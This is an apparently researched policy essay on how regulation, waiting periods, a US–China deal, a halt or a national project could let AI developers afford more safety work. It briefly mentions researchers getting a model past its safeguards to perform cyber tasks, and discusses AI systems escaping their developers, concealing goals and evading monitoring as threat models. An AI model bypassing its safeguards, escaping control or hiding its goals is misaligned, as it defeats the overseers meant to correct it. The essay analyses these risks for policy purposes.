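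Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic. Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5 and got the model to perform cyber tasks it should have refused. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

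In late June, the department let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. On July 1, after 19 days, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the administration approved a general release by July 8. It argues that the administration turned a voluntary process into a licensing system by making an example of Anthropic.

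These events show that an American administration can stop the sale of a frontier model within hours. But as a tax, 19 days is much less than the four months that Anthropic had chosen to hold back its Mythos-class models. The order also restricted one company while its rivals kept selling comparable models, which is the opposite of a common rule. Anthropic said that other available models could already do what had alarmed the government, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported it.

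Secrecy weakens the incentive further. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. A developer that doesn't know the standard cannot tell how much safety work will satisfy it. It may gain more from good relations with officials than from extra safety work. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the shutdown had more to do with the administration's long feud with Anthropic than with the model's danger.

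The legal basis is also uncertain. Export controls cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but Fable 5 stayed on servers that people abroad could use. Reddie observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that nobody has settled what counts as an export in this situation. A court could therefore take this power away from the government.

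Even a public and lawful approval system would do little to slow research if it covered only releases, because a developer could keep using a rejected model internally.

### Amodei's five principles

In June, Amodei proposed a system like the one for aircraft. Models above a computing threshold would have to pass tests by a qualified outsider in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model's deployment if the risks were unacceptable. His essay of November 30 extends this to training and internal use. According to Diario TI's summary, it proposes five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies:

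1. Companies assess a model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train it or use it internally, instead of only at release, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed private testers examine the models. Regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. After a company trains a much more capable model, it waits 60 to 90 days before using that model to advance the next frontier models. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
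5. An agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, sets capability thresholds. A company cannot train or deploy a model beyond them unless its safety has improved to match.

Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum, so that states can demand more.

Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts its enforcement. The major companies already test their models before release and let outsiders test them, so a duty to test changes little unless a bad result has consequences. The second principle provides one, the power to block, but does not say which results would trigger it. He says companies are already giving embedded evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, because full access exposes intellectual property and is expensive and annoying to provide.

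The fifth principle could impose the largest tax, but the essay gives no values for its thresholds. One way to apply it would be to require a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI introduced safety cases for its own decisions in 2026. A law could require developers to make a safety case and set a limit on the risk. If the limit were a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the developer would have to show that the model was incapable of causing one, would not try, or would fail because monitoring would catch it. The developer could not proceed until a regulator accepted the argument.

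Under a cap on risk, the first company to show that a stronger model is safe would gain the most, rather than the first to build one as at present, so spending on alignment would help a company compete. The alignment tax would also adjust to the difficulty of the problem, which it would not do under a law that fixes the share of spending for safety. When the problem was hardest, the cap would hold a developer back until it had done the remaining work.

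But somebody has to judge the argument. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that approving models one by one will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a model might do in future. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval.

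If they are right about the science, the result depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that had to prove a model dangerous before blocking it would let nearly everything through. If developers had to prove safety, they could release nothing new until the science improved, which would amount to a pause. The fifth principle is therefore compatible with either a tiny alignment tax or an enormous one, and Congress has not yet written the wording that would determine which.

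The regulator's resources also matter. CAISI, which might set thresholds for the whole industry, has $10 million in funding, according to ChinaTalk. That is about half the combined annual budgets of two nonprofit testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, which Alexander estimates at $5 million and $15 million.

### How much would a waiting period slow research?

The waiting period in the fourth principle would delay progress by less than its full two or three months for each new generation of models, because researchers would keep working with the older model. If a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, a wait of W days delays progress by W × (1 − 1/s) days.

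Suppose that the new model speeds up research by a quarter. During a 90-day wait, researchers do 90 days' work at the old speed instead of 112.5. Once they can use the new model, they need 18 days to make up the missing 22.5 days' work, so the wait delays them by 18 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the delay is 45 days. The tax therefore grows as AI becomes more important to research, which is when Amodei most wants a brake, but it can never exceed the length of the wait. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay its research by less than three days in the first case and by a week in the second.

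Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed periods were "too fast", and that nothing in the essay would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The formula supports this unless new models arrive very often. At 18 days per generation, developers would need about 20 generations to gain one year, the least Amodei wants. An agency could extend the wait, so the principle could become stronger.

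### What counts as capability research?

A speed limit on capability research has to define what counts as capability research. Amodei distinguishes between AI that assists in developing models and full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he thinks models cannot yet build their successors on their own but could soon.

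Much of the work is hard to classify as either alignment or capabilities research. The training behind InstructGPT was alignment research by any ordinary definition, but it also made the model more useful. Better monitoring may let a company run more AI agents at once, which speeds up all its research. A new model that writes practice tasks for safety training may also write tasks that teach its successor to program.

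If the law restricts projects based on their purpose, companies can relabel their work. If it restricts them based on their effects, it covers almost everything, including alignment research that makes models more reliable. Inspectors can more easily check compliance with a list of prohibited activities, but researchers can find methods that nobody thought to list.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, prefers a list of the riskiest kinds of automated research, with thresholds beyond which they are likely to become dangerous. A company that crossed a threshold would have reasons to move computing power and staff to serving customers, building applications or doing research that makes further automation safer. Under this approach, companies could keep running chatbots and selling coding tools at full scale. The institute acknowledges that capabilities might still improve much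 faster than they do today.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, warns against regulating recursive self-improvement too broadly. AI has long helped to improve AI, much as other technologies are used in their own production. The author would make it illegal to let AI control the development of its successors with little practical human oversight, but fears that broader rules will treat ordinary research tools as a threat and ban progress in fields such as biomedicine.

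The narrow definition lets developers avoid most of the alignment tax. A company could let AI do nearly all the work, keep a few people in charge of the important decisions, and advance as fast as those people could approve the results. A law limited to this danger would help keep humans in control of the process but would give alignment researchers little extra time.

Limiting the computing power for capability research would slow progress more directly. The common rule in Gan's model takes away most of that computing power even when the delay is limited to a year, and no AI law restricts it nearly that much. To enforce such a limit, inspectors would have to classify the jobs running in each data centre and watch for capability research disguised as customer service. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to computing caps.

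The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, avoids some of these distinctions by halting more AI development. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. It would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law. During the pause, American developers could take on almost any alignment tax, because none of them could sell a more advanced model. But a permanent ban would leave no reward for aligning a superintelligent system, so private funding for that research might disappear.

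### Is the real cost money or speed?

Alexander starts his estimate of the cost of safety laws with testing. METR and Apollo Research already do much of what bills like SB 53 and the RAISE Act would require, on a combined budget of $20 million a year. If a large company had to pay $25 million for the same work, that would be about a thousandth of the cost of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1%. He adds perhaps another 1% for later laws that might require outside audits and chips that report their location. On these figures, if American companies could previously train a model ten times as large as China's best, they could still train one 9.8 times as large.

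Rohit Krishnan replies in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that the calculation holds only if safety work can be separated from everything else. In a real organization, engineers wait for approvals, avoid projects that might cause legal trouble and iterate more slowly. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, but he thinks it slows the business by far more than 2.5%. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks.

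Neither writer had measurements of compliance costs. Alexander wrote before SB 53 took effect, and his 1% figure was suggested by people in the industry. Krishnan's example shows that compliance can cost more than its share of payroll, but he does not measure how much more. He also concedes that Facebook presumably thinks its lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a 2% increase in costs puts it about five days behind, while a review that delays training for 30 days sets it back as much as a 12% increase in costs. Krishnan is therefore right that a modest wait could outweigh all the direct expenses in Alexander's estimate. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require developers to wait for approval, so Alexander's figure is plausible for the laws he was discussing. Laws that add only 1–2% to costs, however, do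 not make developers pay a large alignment tax.

Drug approval shows how much cost an industry can bear when no company may sell without approval. According to Amodei, a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, used company data on 106 drugs to estimate that each approved drug required about $1.4 billion in direct spending. Including the return that investors gave up while waiting raised the total to about $2.6 billion, so nearly half of the total came from the wait. These figures overstate the cost of regulation, because companies would do some of the research and pay for some of the failures even without regulation.

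The pharmaceutical industry survives such delays partly because its rivals face them too, and partly because of conditions that AI lacks. A patent keeps competitors from copying a drug after approval, so the company can recover its costs, while an AI company may lose its lead within months. A drugmaker also earns nothing from an unapproved drug, whereas an AI company can use an unapproved model in its own research. Drug trials measure outcomes such as survival, but no accepted test shows whether a model is concealing its goals. A common rule could let AI developers bear a much larger tax than they do now, but the drug industry's example is not evidence that they could bear a seven-year delay.

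### Relocation, capture and slow lawmaking

Companies often warn that strict laws will drive them abroad, but few would move to avoid a 1% cost. A year's delay would give them a much stronger reason to leave, but a frontier developer could not quickly replace its huge data centres and advanced chips in another country. The American government also controls the export of those chips, so a developer that moved abroad to avoid an American limit on the pace of AI development would probably need the government's permission to rebuild.

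The EU is in a weaker position. Its Act covers developers anywhere in the world that sell models in the Union, so a developer can't avoid it by moving its head office. But a developer can avoid it by training and selling a model only outside the EU, so the most the Act can cost a developer is the value of its European customers. Foreign developers that don't need American chips or Western customers are beyond the reach of both systems, and only an agreement between states could bind them.

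Regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, is a more immediate problem. Charlie Bullock of the policy organization LawAI praised Amodei's November essay but pointed out that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, was much weaker than the five principles. It would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. As a test, Bullock proposed writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's proposal, published hours after Amodei's essay, relies on standards agreed among companies and gives government no specific role.

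A president can also capture a regulator. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party, but not the opposition, early access to a new model, or that blocks one company's model and approves a competitor's because the president's family has invested in the competitor. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that any new rule should avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage and avoid creating mechanisms that someone is likely to misuse, two conditions that the June shutdown did not meet.

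These safeguards add time to lawmaking, which is already slow. Amodei writes that in the several years Congress may take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to a data centre full of geniuses. Illinois will require its first audits about 18 months after signing its law, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. By contrast, the Commerce Department shut down Fable 5 within hours, using powers it already claimed.

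Congress could combine some of that speed with public rules by setting the goals in law and letting an agency set thresholds and waiting periods, as Amodei proposes. The agency might need exemptions from ordinary rulemaking procedures, which can take years. But those procedures exist to prevent the kind of arbitrary decisions that critics saw in June, so Congress would have to replace them with other protections, such as a quick appeal to a court.

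Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), their election victory made strong AI legislation much more likely, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

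## Could the United States and China hold each other to a slower pace?

An American law, however strict, cannot stop a Chinese company from training its next model. American developers can therefore slow down only by about as much as their lead over China, which is a matter of months.

A verified agreement between the two countries would greatly loosen this limit. Their nearest rival would then be a secret project running on whatever chips the inspectors had missed. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports an estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research until humans can no longer control its progress. The estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind some of Gan's inputs. If it is right, the two countries could delay for about ten years, rather than months, without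 being overtaken.

### Plan A, step by step

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes such a deal through a year-by-year story in which the United States makes only good decisions while other countries pursue their own interests. It calls the story a recommendation, not a prediction, and puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, says that even if events did go that way, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

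In the story, an American president decides after a series of alarming incidents that the race is out of control, and a deal with China begins in 2029. China accepts because it has similar fears and is losing, so an enforced tie would improve its position. Both countries stop new training runs for about six months. Engineers convert existing data centres so that they can serve customers but not train large models, and start building new data centres for training.

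The two governments then take control of the chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries can check that new ones go to licensed buyers. Older chips are mostly in huge data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records help trace the rest. The group estimates that governments could find 98.5% of them. They would move these chips to licensed sites, where each country's auditors and monitoring devices could see what the other was running. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the story's text, writes in Astral Codex Ten that the devices would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo expects the first ones to cost less than $10 billion in all, and later ones to add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

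Companies must also publish what happens in their training data centres, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations and model weights stay private. Anyone who had the weights could remove a model's safeguards. Kokotajlo distrusts ordinary auditors, who might visit once a month or mistake dangerous work for harmless alignment research. If the logs are public, a rival company with a strong incentive to find fault can read them the same day. Some of his co-authors thought normal auditing would probably be enough. He considers full transparency the part of the plan least likely to happen.

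Each country, rather than a world regulator, decides what is safe and licenses its own companies, under a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time. A developer that wants to go further makes a safety case to its national regulator, and foreign governments, academics and competitors can challenge it. If China's regulator approves a method that lets models keep learning on the job, and American experts think it would defeat existing alignment techniques, the United States could protest, impose tariffs or, as a last resort, destroy the computers involved. Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators will approve something dangerous, most likely in the first years, when they know least.

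AI improves at roughly its historical pace until about 2035, when it matches top human experts in almost every profession. Capabilities then stop rising for several years, although companies keep adding chips and running more copies. Developers confine these systems to secure data centres and use many of them to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and the pause can be extended if alignment is still unsolved.

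The plan assumes that fast AI progress requires large clusters of chips; otherwise, the missing 1.5% would matter much more. It also assumes that both governments will recognise the danger in time. In about 100 war games that the group has run, players representing the United States and China agreed fairly often to shut AI down, but usually only after an AI had escaped. The players were people interested in the subject, so the games are weak evidence of what governments would do, but it is plausible that governments would also agree too late.

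The deal must also survive for a decade, and the precedents are mixed. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He sees this as a reason not to go too slowly. Another reason is that better chips and algorithms might eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous model, and no inspector could find every machine of that size.

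### The "dry tinder" objection

Plan A lets computing power grow while it restrains algorithms, partly so that developers can bear a large alignment tax. Kokotajlo gives the example of a safe method that needs ten times as much computing power as the unsafe one, which would be ruinous in a competitive market. Under Plan A, the world's stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, so developers could make up the loss in around 17 months. From 2034 growth slows to between 1.3-fold and twofold a year, and making up the same loss would take three to ten years. The plan therefore helps most with computing-intensive methods that researchers discover early.

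But the chips used to meet the alignment tax would also make a renewed race faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to a city that holds back a fire while filling its streets with flammable buildings. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table applies this estimate to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. Its first row covers a deal that collapses after only one year.

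| Deal collapses in | Growth in computing since 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 5-fold | 3 times as fast | 4 months |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25 times as fast | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | 600 times as fast | Less than a day |

Banned techniques would also accumulate, because companies would publish new algorithms even when governments judged them too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could then adopt years of these improvements almost at once. As more countries acquired enough chips, more of them could do this, and each would have a reason to do it first if it suspected the others might.

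Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy what the other had built since the deal began, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before it.

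Forethought doubts that this would work. An explosion might be over within days, so inspectors would have to detect cheating, and governments respond to it, in less time than that. Meanwhile, the cheating country could copy its model weights elsewhere and send troops to defend its data centres. A third major power would also make the arrangement harder to balance. If China could reach some of Europe's data centres but the United States could not, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

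The most serious doubt is whether a government would choose to punish a cheater. The fear of retaliation that stops countries from attacking in nuclear deterrence would here discourage them from punishing cheaters, because they would lose their own data centres in return. The punishing country would probably have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots too, since the cheater could otherwise rebuild quickly, and by the late 2030s that could mean destroying most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because countries would keep their older chips in storage and destroying the new ones would cut its computing from about half of America's to a tenth.

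Kokotajlo accepts much of this. He wants destroying the chips to be so expensive that nobody threatens it over a tariff, and concedes that governments might therefore be unwilling to go through with it. But he argues that they would back out only if the danger seemed moderate after years of alignment research and public scrutiny, which would still be better than the race he expects now. He also points out that an algorithm, unlike a chip, can't be destroyed once it exists.

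The first part of that reply is convincing only to someone who already expects disaster. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, making it 100 times as fast hardly matters. But if the risk without Plan A is 10%, because a shortage of chips would keep progress gradual, Plan A could create the explosion it is meant to prevent. Researchers would know more about alignment in 2033 than in 2030, which would reduce the risk, but they would have very little time to apply that knowledge if everything happened in two weeks.

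Forethought leans towards the opposite approach: banning new chips and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. This would leave fewer chips to fuel a sudden surge in AI progress. Governments could also allow more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to dismantle a booming industry. The drawbacks are that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and that developers with fewer chips might have to use more efficient models whose reasoning nobody can read. Kokotajlo called Forethought's approach a very reasonable alternative. Neither side claims to be sure which approach is safer.

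### Halting instead of slowing down

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the risks of advanced AI since 2000, wants a longer and stricter stop. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They would then use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that lasts, possibly for decades, until researchers have good reason to think they can resume safely.

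The Off Switch could have several settings, such as a domestic version that needs no treaty or a ban on only some activities. In a Halt, governments could first deal with any immediate emergency, such as an AI that had escaped from its developer, then agree on a pause of months to years, and use that time to prepare a long-term moratorium. Governments can prepare the switch without committing to use it, so even one that doubts the danger of misaligned AI might want a switch for use against terrorists or a reckless rival.

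Like the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a Halt would allow almost any alignment tax, but it would also bind foreign developers. Researchers could abandon today's methods and spend 20 years on a different kind of AI. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a Halt is not a complete strategy, and they mostly leave open how development would resume.

| | Plan A | Forethought's alternative | MIRI's Halt |
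|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Rapid growth at monitored sites | None at first | Production continues under monitoring |
| Better algorithms | Public, with a ban on dangerous ones | Slow progress | A ban on frontier research |
| Stronger models | Up to human experts by about 2035, superintelligence in 2040 | Gradual improvement through software | None until researchers can justify it |
| Main danger | Collapse of the deal after years of chip building | Leaks to secret projects | A secret project that advances while everyone else stands still |

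The dry tinder objection also applies to a Halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, lets companies keep making and using chips so that the world can benefit from them. If the treaty collapsed after ten years, countries would resume the race with far more computing power, but without ten years of published algorithms to exploit.

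A commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement suggested dismantling the whole supply chain instead, including the chip factories and the machines that equip them. The commenter estimated that countries would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild it and train frontier models again. One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be a greater threat if nobody else had any. The choice between slowing and halting therefore depends partly on how long governments can keep an agreement. Kokotajlo says he might prefer a shutdown if he became convinced that stable deals could last for decades.

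### What could inspectors verify?

The simplest restriction is to switch the chips off, and inspectors can check this without new technology. Kokotajlo points out that they could walk through a data centre and feel that the chips are cold. A shutdown would be extremely expensive because idle chips earn nothing, so most proposals are designed to let the chips serve customers while preventing forbidden training.

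According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, inspectors can tell much more easily whether a company is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. This difference mattered less when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, because it was unclear whether existing models could do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. Now that AI is helping to develop new AI, a data centre can speed progress towards superintelligence without training any models. Inspectors might therefore have to examine what the models there are working on, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

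Algorithms are even harder to control. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites Peter Barnett's estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required less computing capacity to develop than that of eight H100s, a common AI chip. This comes to around 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 starts to apply to a model. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

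Some facts make secret research easier to police. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need enough chips to test its ideas at scale. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI research. Scher guesses that making this research a crime would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. Automation could undo the advantage of having so few researchers to monitor, because a copied AI researcher is much harder to find than a human one.

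Scher lists 28 possible measures, some of which are not ready to use. Many have precedents:

- A US program for reporting financial crimes pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could add asylum for a whistleblower's family.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections of any site in another member country, but no country has ever used it.
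- American nuclear plants have had full-time resident inspectors since 1978. Leading AI companies could have them too.
- AI systems could read a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing secrets to foreign inspectors. Inspectors would first have to make sure that nobody had tampered with those systems, and that the company had submitted all its code.

Kokotajlo argues that small secret projects need not ruin a deal. If a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with 1% of the world's chips, companies with nearly all of them could do it in a few months, so the present race would be even more alarming. If progress depends on large amounts of computing, the hidden project would be slow. The argument is a good reason not to dismiss a deal because some cheating is possible. But if a hidden project could succeed in two years, the argument shows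 only that racing without a deal is worse, and a deal could still fail.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that verification could become much harder if algorithms improve or if developers learn to spread training over many small sites. Verification tools are also at an early stage. In 2026 the Institute for Progress was still recommending that the US government and industry form a consortium to build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre.

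### Would Washington and Beijing agree?

Even if a deal could be verified, the two countries would still have to agree on how much each should gain from it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Kokotajlo's response to this kind of worry is that Chinese intelligence services are probably obtaining the algorithms anyway, and that the United States would keep more computing power than China throughout. That might reassure an American negotiator about the first few years, but it would be less reassuring about the deal breaking down in the late 2030s, when China could have caught up in both algorithms and chip technology.

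Kokotajlo now thinks the story should have begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. For example, the government could require frontier companies to use 80% of their computing for customers and 20% for research and training. He guesses that companies now use about half for research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by 25–50%. Inspectors could check such a broad division fairly easily. The American government would also be more believable at a summit if it had already restrained its own industry than if it were racing. However, China might catch up a little before it agreed to anything.

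In July, Kokotajlo doubted that China's leaders took loss of control very seriously. But in November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is not a negotiating position, but it makes it more plausible that China is interested in some kind of limit.

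The official talks have been much narrower than any of these plans. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, describes the first substantive joint statement on AI and national security by the two countries' presidents, in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and the two have published reports on terminology so that each side knows what the other means.

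After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel does not slow either country down, but it could help in the emergency stage of MIRI's plan, because a government that discovered an escaped AI could warn the other government before the latter mistook the AI's actions for an attack.

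Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. If the agreement holds, it would rule out one of Forethought's suggested repairs to Plan A, which is to let AI systems bomb a cheater's data centres without human approval.

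None of the reported terms limits training or requires chip counts or inspections. In the same month, a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Kokotajlo thinks export controls have probably made a deal less likely, partly because they encourage smuggling. If Chinese officials don't know where the smuggled chips are, they cannot prove to the United States that no secret project is using them. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them. Each government could also start registering the chips on its own territory now, without waiting for the other to agree.

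## Would a government-run project spend more on alignment?

A government that ran AI development itself would not depend on sales and could merge rival domestic companies, so it could bear a larger alignment tax than any single company, even without a deal with China. But it would still fear foreign rivals, and it might want the AI mainly for its armed forces.

### Four kinds of government involvement

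The most far-reaching proposal is a national project that absorbs the leading companies. Barnett and Scher describe such a scenario for the United States, though they advise against it. The government might nationalise the companies, start its own project, or begin with a partnership and gradually take full control. One legal tool they mention is Title I of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies put government orders first. Some supporters of nationalisation worry more about private power than about alignment. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to letting oligarchs control such a dangerous technology.

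In a public–private consortium, companies lend computing power and models to a government programme but keep their own businesses. A government could also use its powers to secure a national lead and leave the companies in charge of development. Greenblatt's Plan B, in which the US government secures one to three years for safety work, could work this way or through a national project. Several governments could also own a laboratory together.

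| Form | Who decides how much safety to buy | Pressure that remains | Nearest example in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The president and the officials in charge | Rival states, and rival teams inside the project | None |
| Public–private consortium | Each company, for its own models | Nearly all of the commercial race | The US Genesis Mission |
| State-secured lead | The companies, within any rules the government sets | Rival states, and other domestic companies unless a common rule binds them | US chip export controls, in part |
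| International laboratory | Member governments, by vote | States outside the project, and disputes among members | The European Future AI Initiative, on a small scale |

A consortium barely changes how much a company can spend on alignment, because its members still compete for customers. As with export controls, a lead secured by the government helps little unless the government also sets a common rule for developers or backs a single one. A developer with government backing would still answer to its investors.

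### What would a merger gain?

In the earlier example, a company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of China. A merger of the American companies would let the same researchers spend seven months of lead on safety instead of three. A rule binding all of those companies would also allow seven months, so this gain doesn't require a merger.

Pooled computing power might lengthen the lead. If three equal companies combined their chips, the project would have three times as much computing power as each had alone. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, that is worth about nine and a half months of growth. Adding that to the seven-month lead gives more than 16 months, which is within the range of Plan B. The estimate is generous because it assumes that progress depends only on computing power and ignores the time that engineers from rival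 companies would need to learn to work together.

The merged project would also gain these extra months by developing AI faster. Suppose that the leading American company would build a dangerous model in month 20 and a Chinese developer in month 27. The merged project might build one in month 10 or 11 and then stop for about 16 months. Its researchers would have much longer to study a dangerous model, but the model would exist about nine months sooner, and the Chinese developer would still build its own in month 27. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) calls this a paradox, since speeding up American development could reduce racing later by giving the United States more time to spare. The argument works only if the project actually stops once it has built a dangerous model.

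A merger might instead slow development. Forethought expects a central project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive than several competing ones. Slower progress would give alignment researchers more time, but it would shorten the lead over China.

The case for a single project is stronger on security, because it would give attackers fewer security systems to breach and could use the government's best protection. But it would be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and with greater effort. If it grew larger than the companies it replaced, it would have more staff and buildings to infiltrate. Forethought therefore thinks a merger is more likely to protect models from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them. The government could also protect several companies without merging them.

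A national project could afford more researchers and computing. Barnett and Scher note that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, that would be $150 billion a year, or two to six training runs at the price Alexander guessed for GPT-6. Such a budget could cover a very large development tax, but money could not recover months lost to a rival state, so how long the project could delay would still depend on its lead.

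### Would China speed up too?

If China responded by merging three equal companies of its own, it would gain the same nine and a half months. The American lead would fall back to seven months, and both countries would reach dangerous models sooner. Forethought thinks the race between them would probably intensify. China might also try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips.

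Politics could stop the United States from using even a long lead for alignment work. A government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would find it hard to justify pausing the project once it was ahead. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* reports that in 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Officials with that mandate would have to justify every month of safety work as an exception to it.

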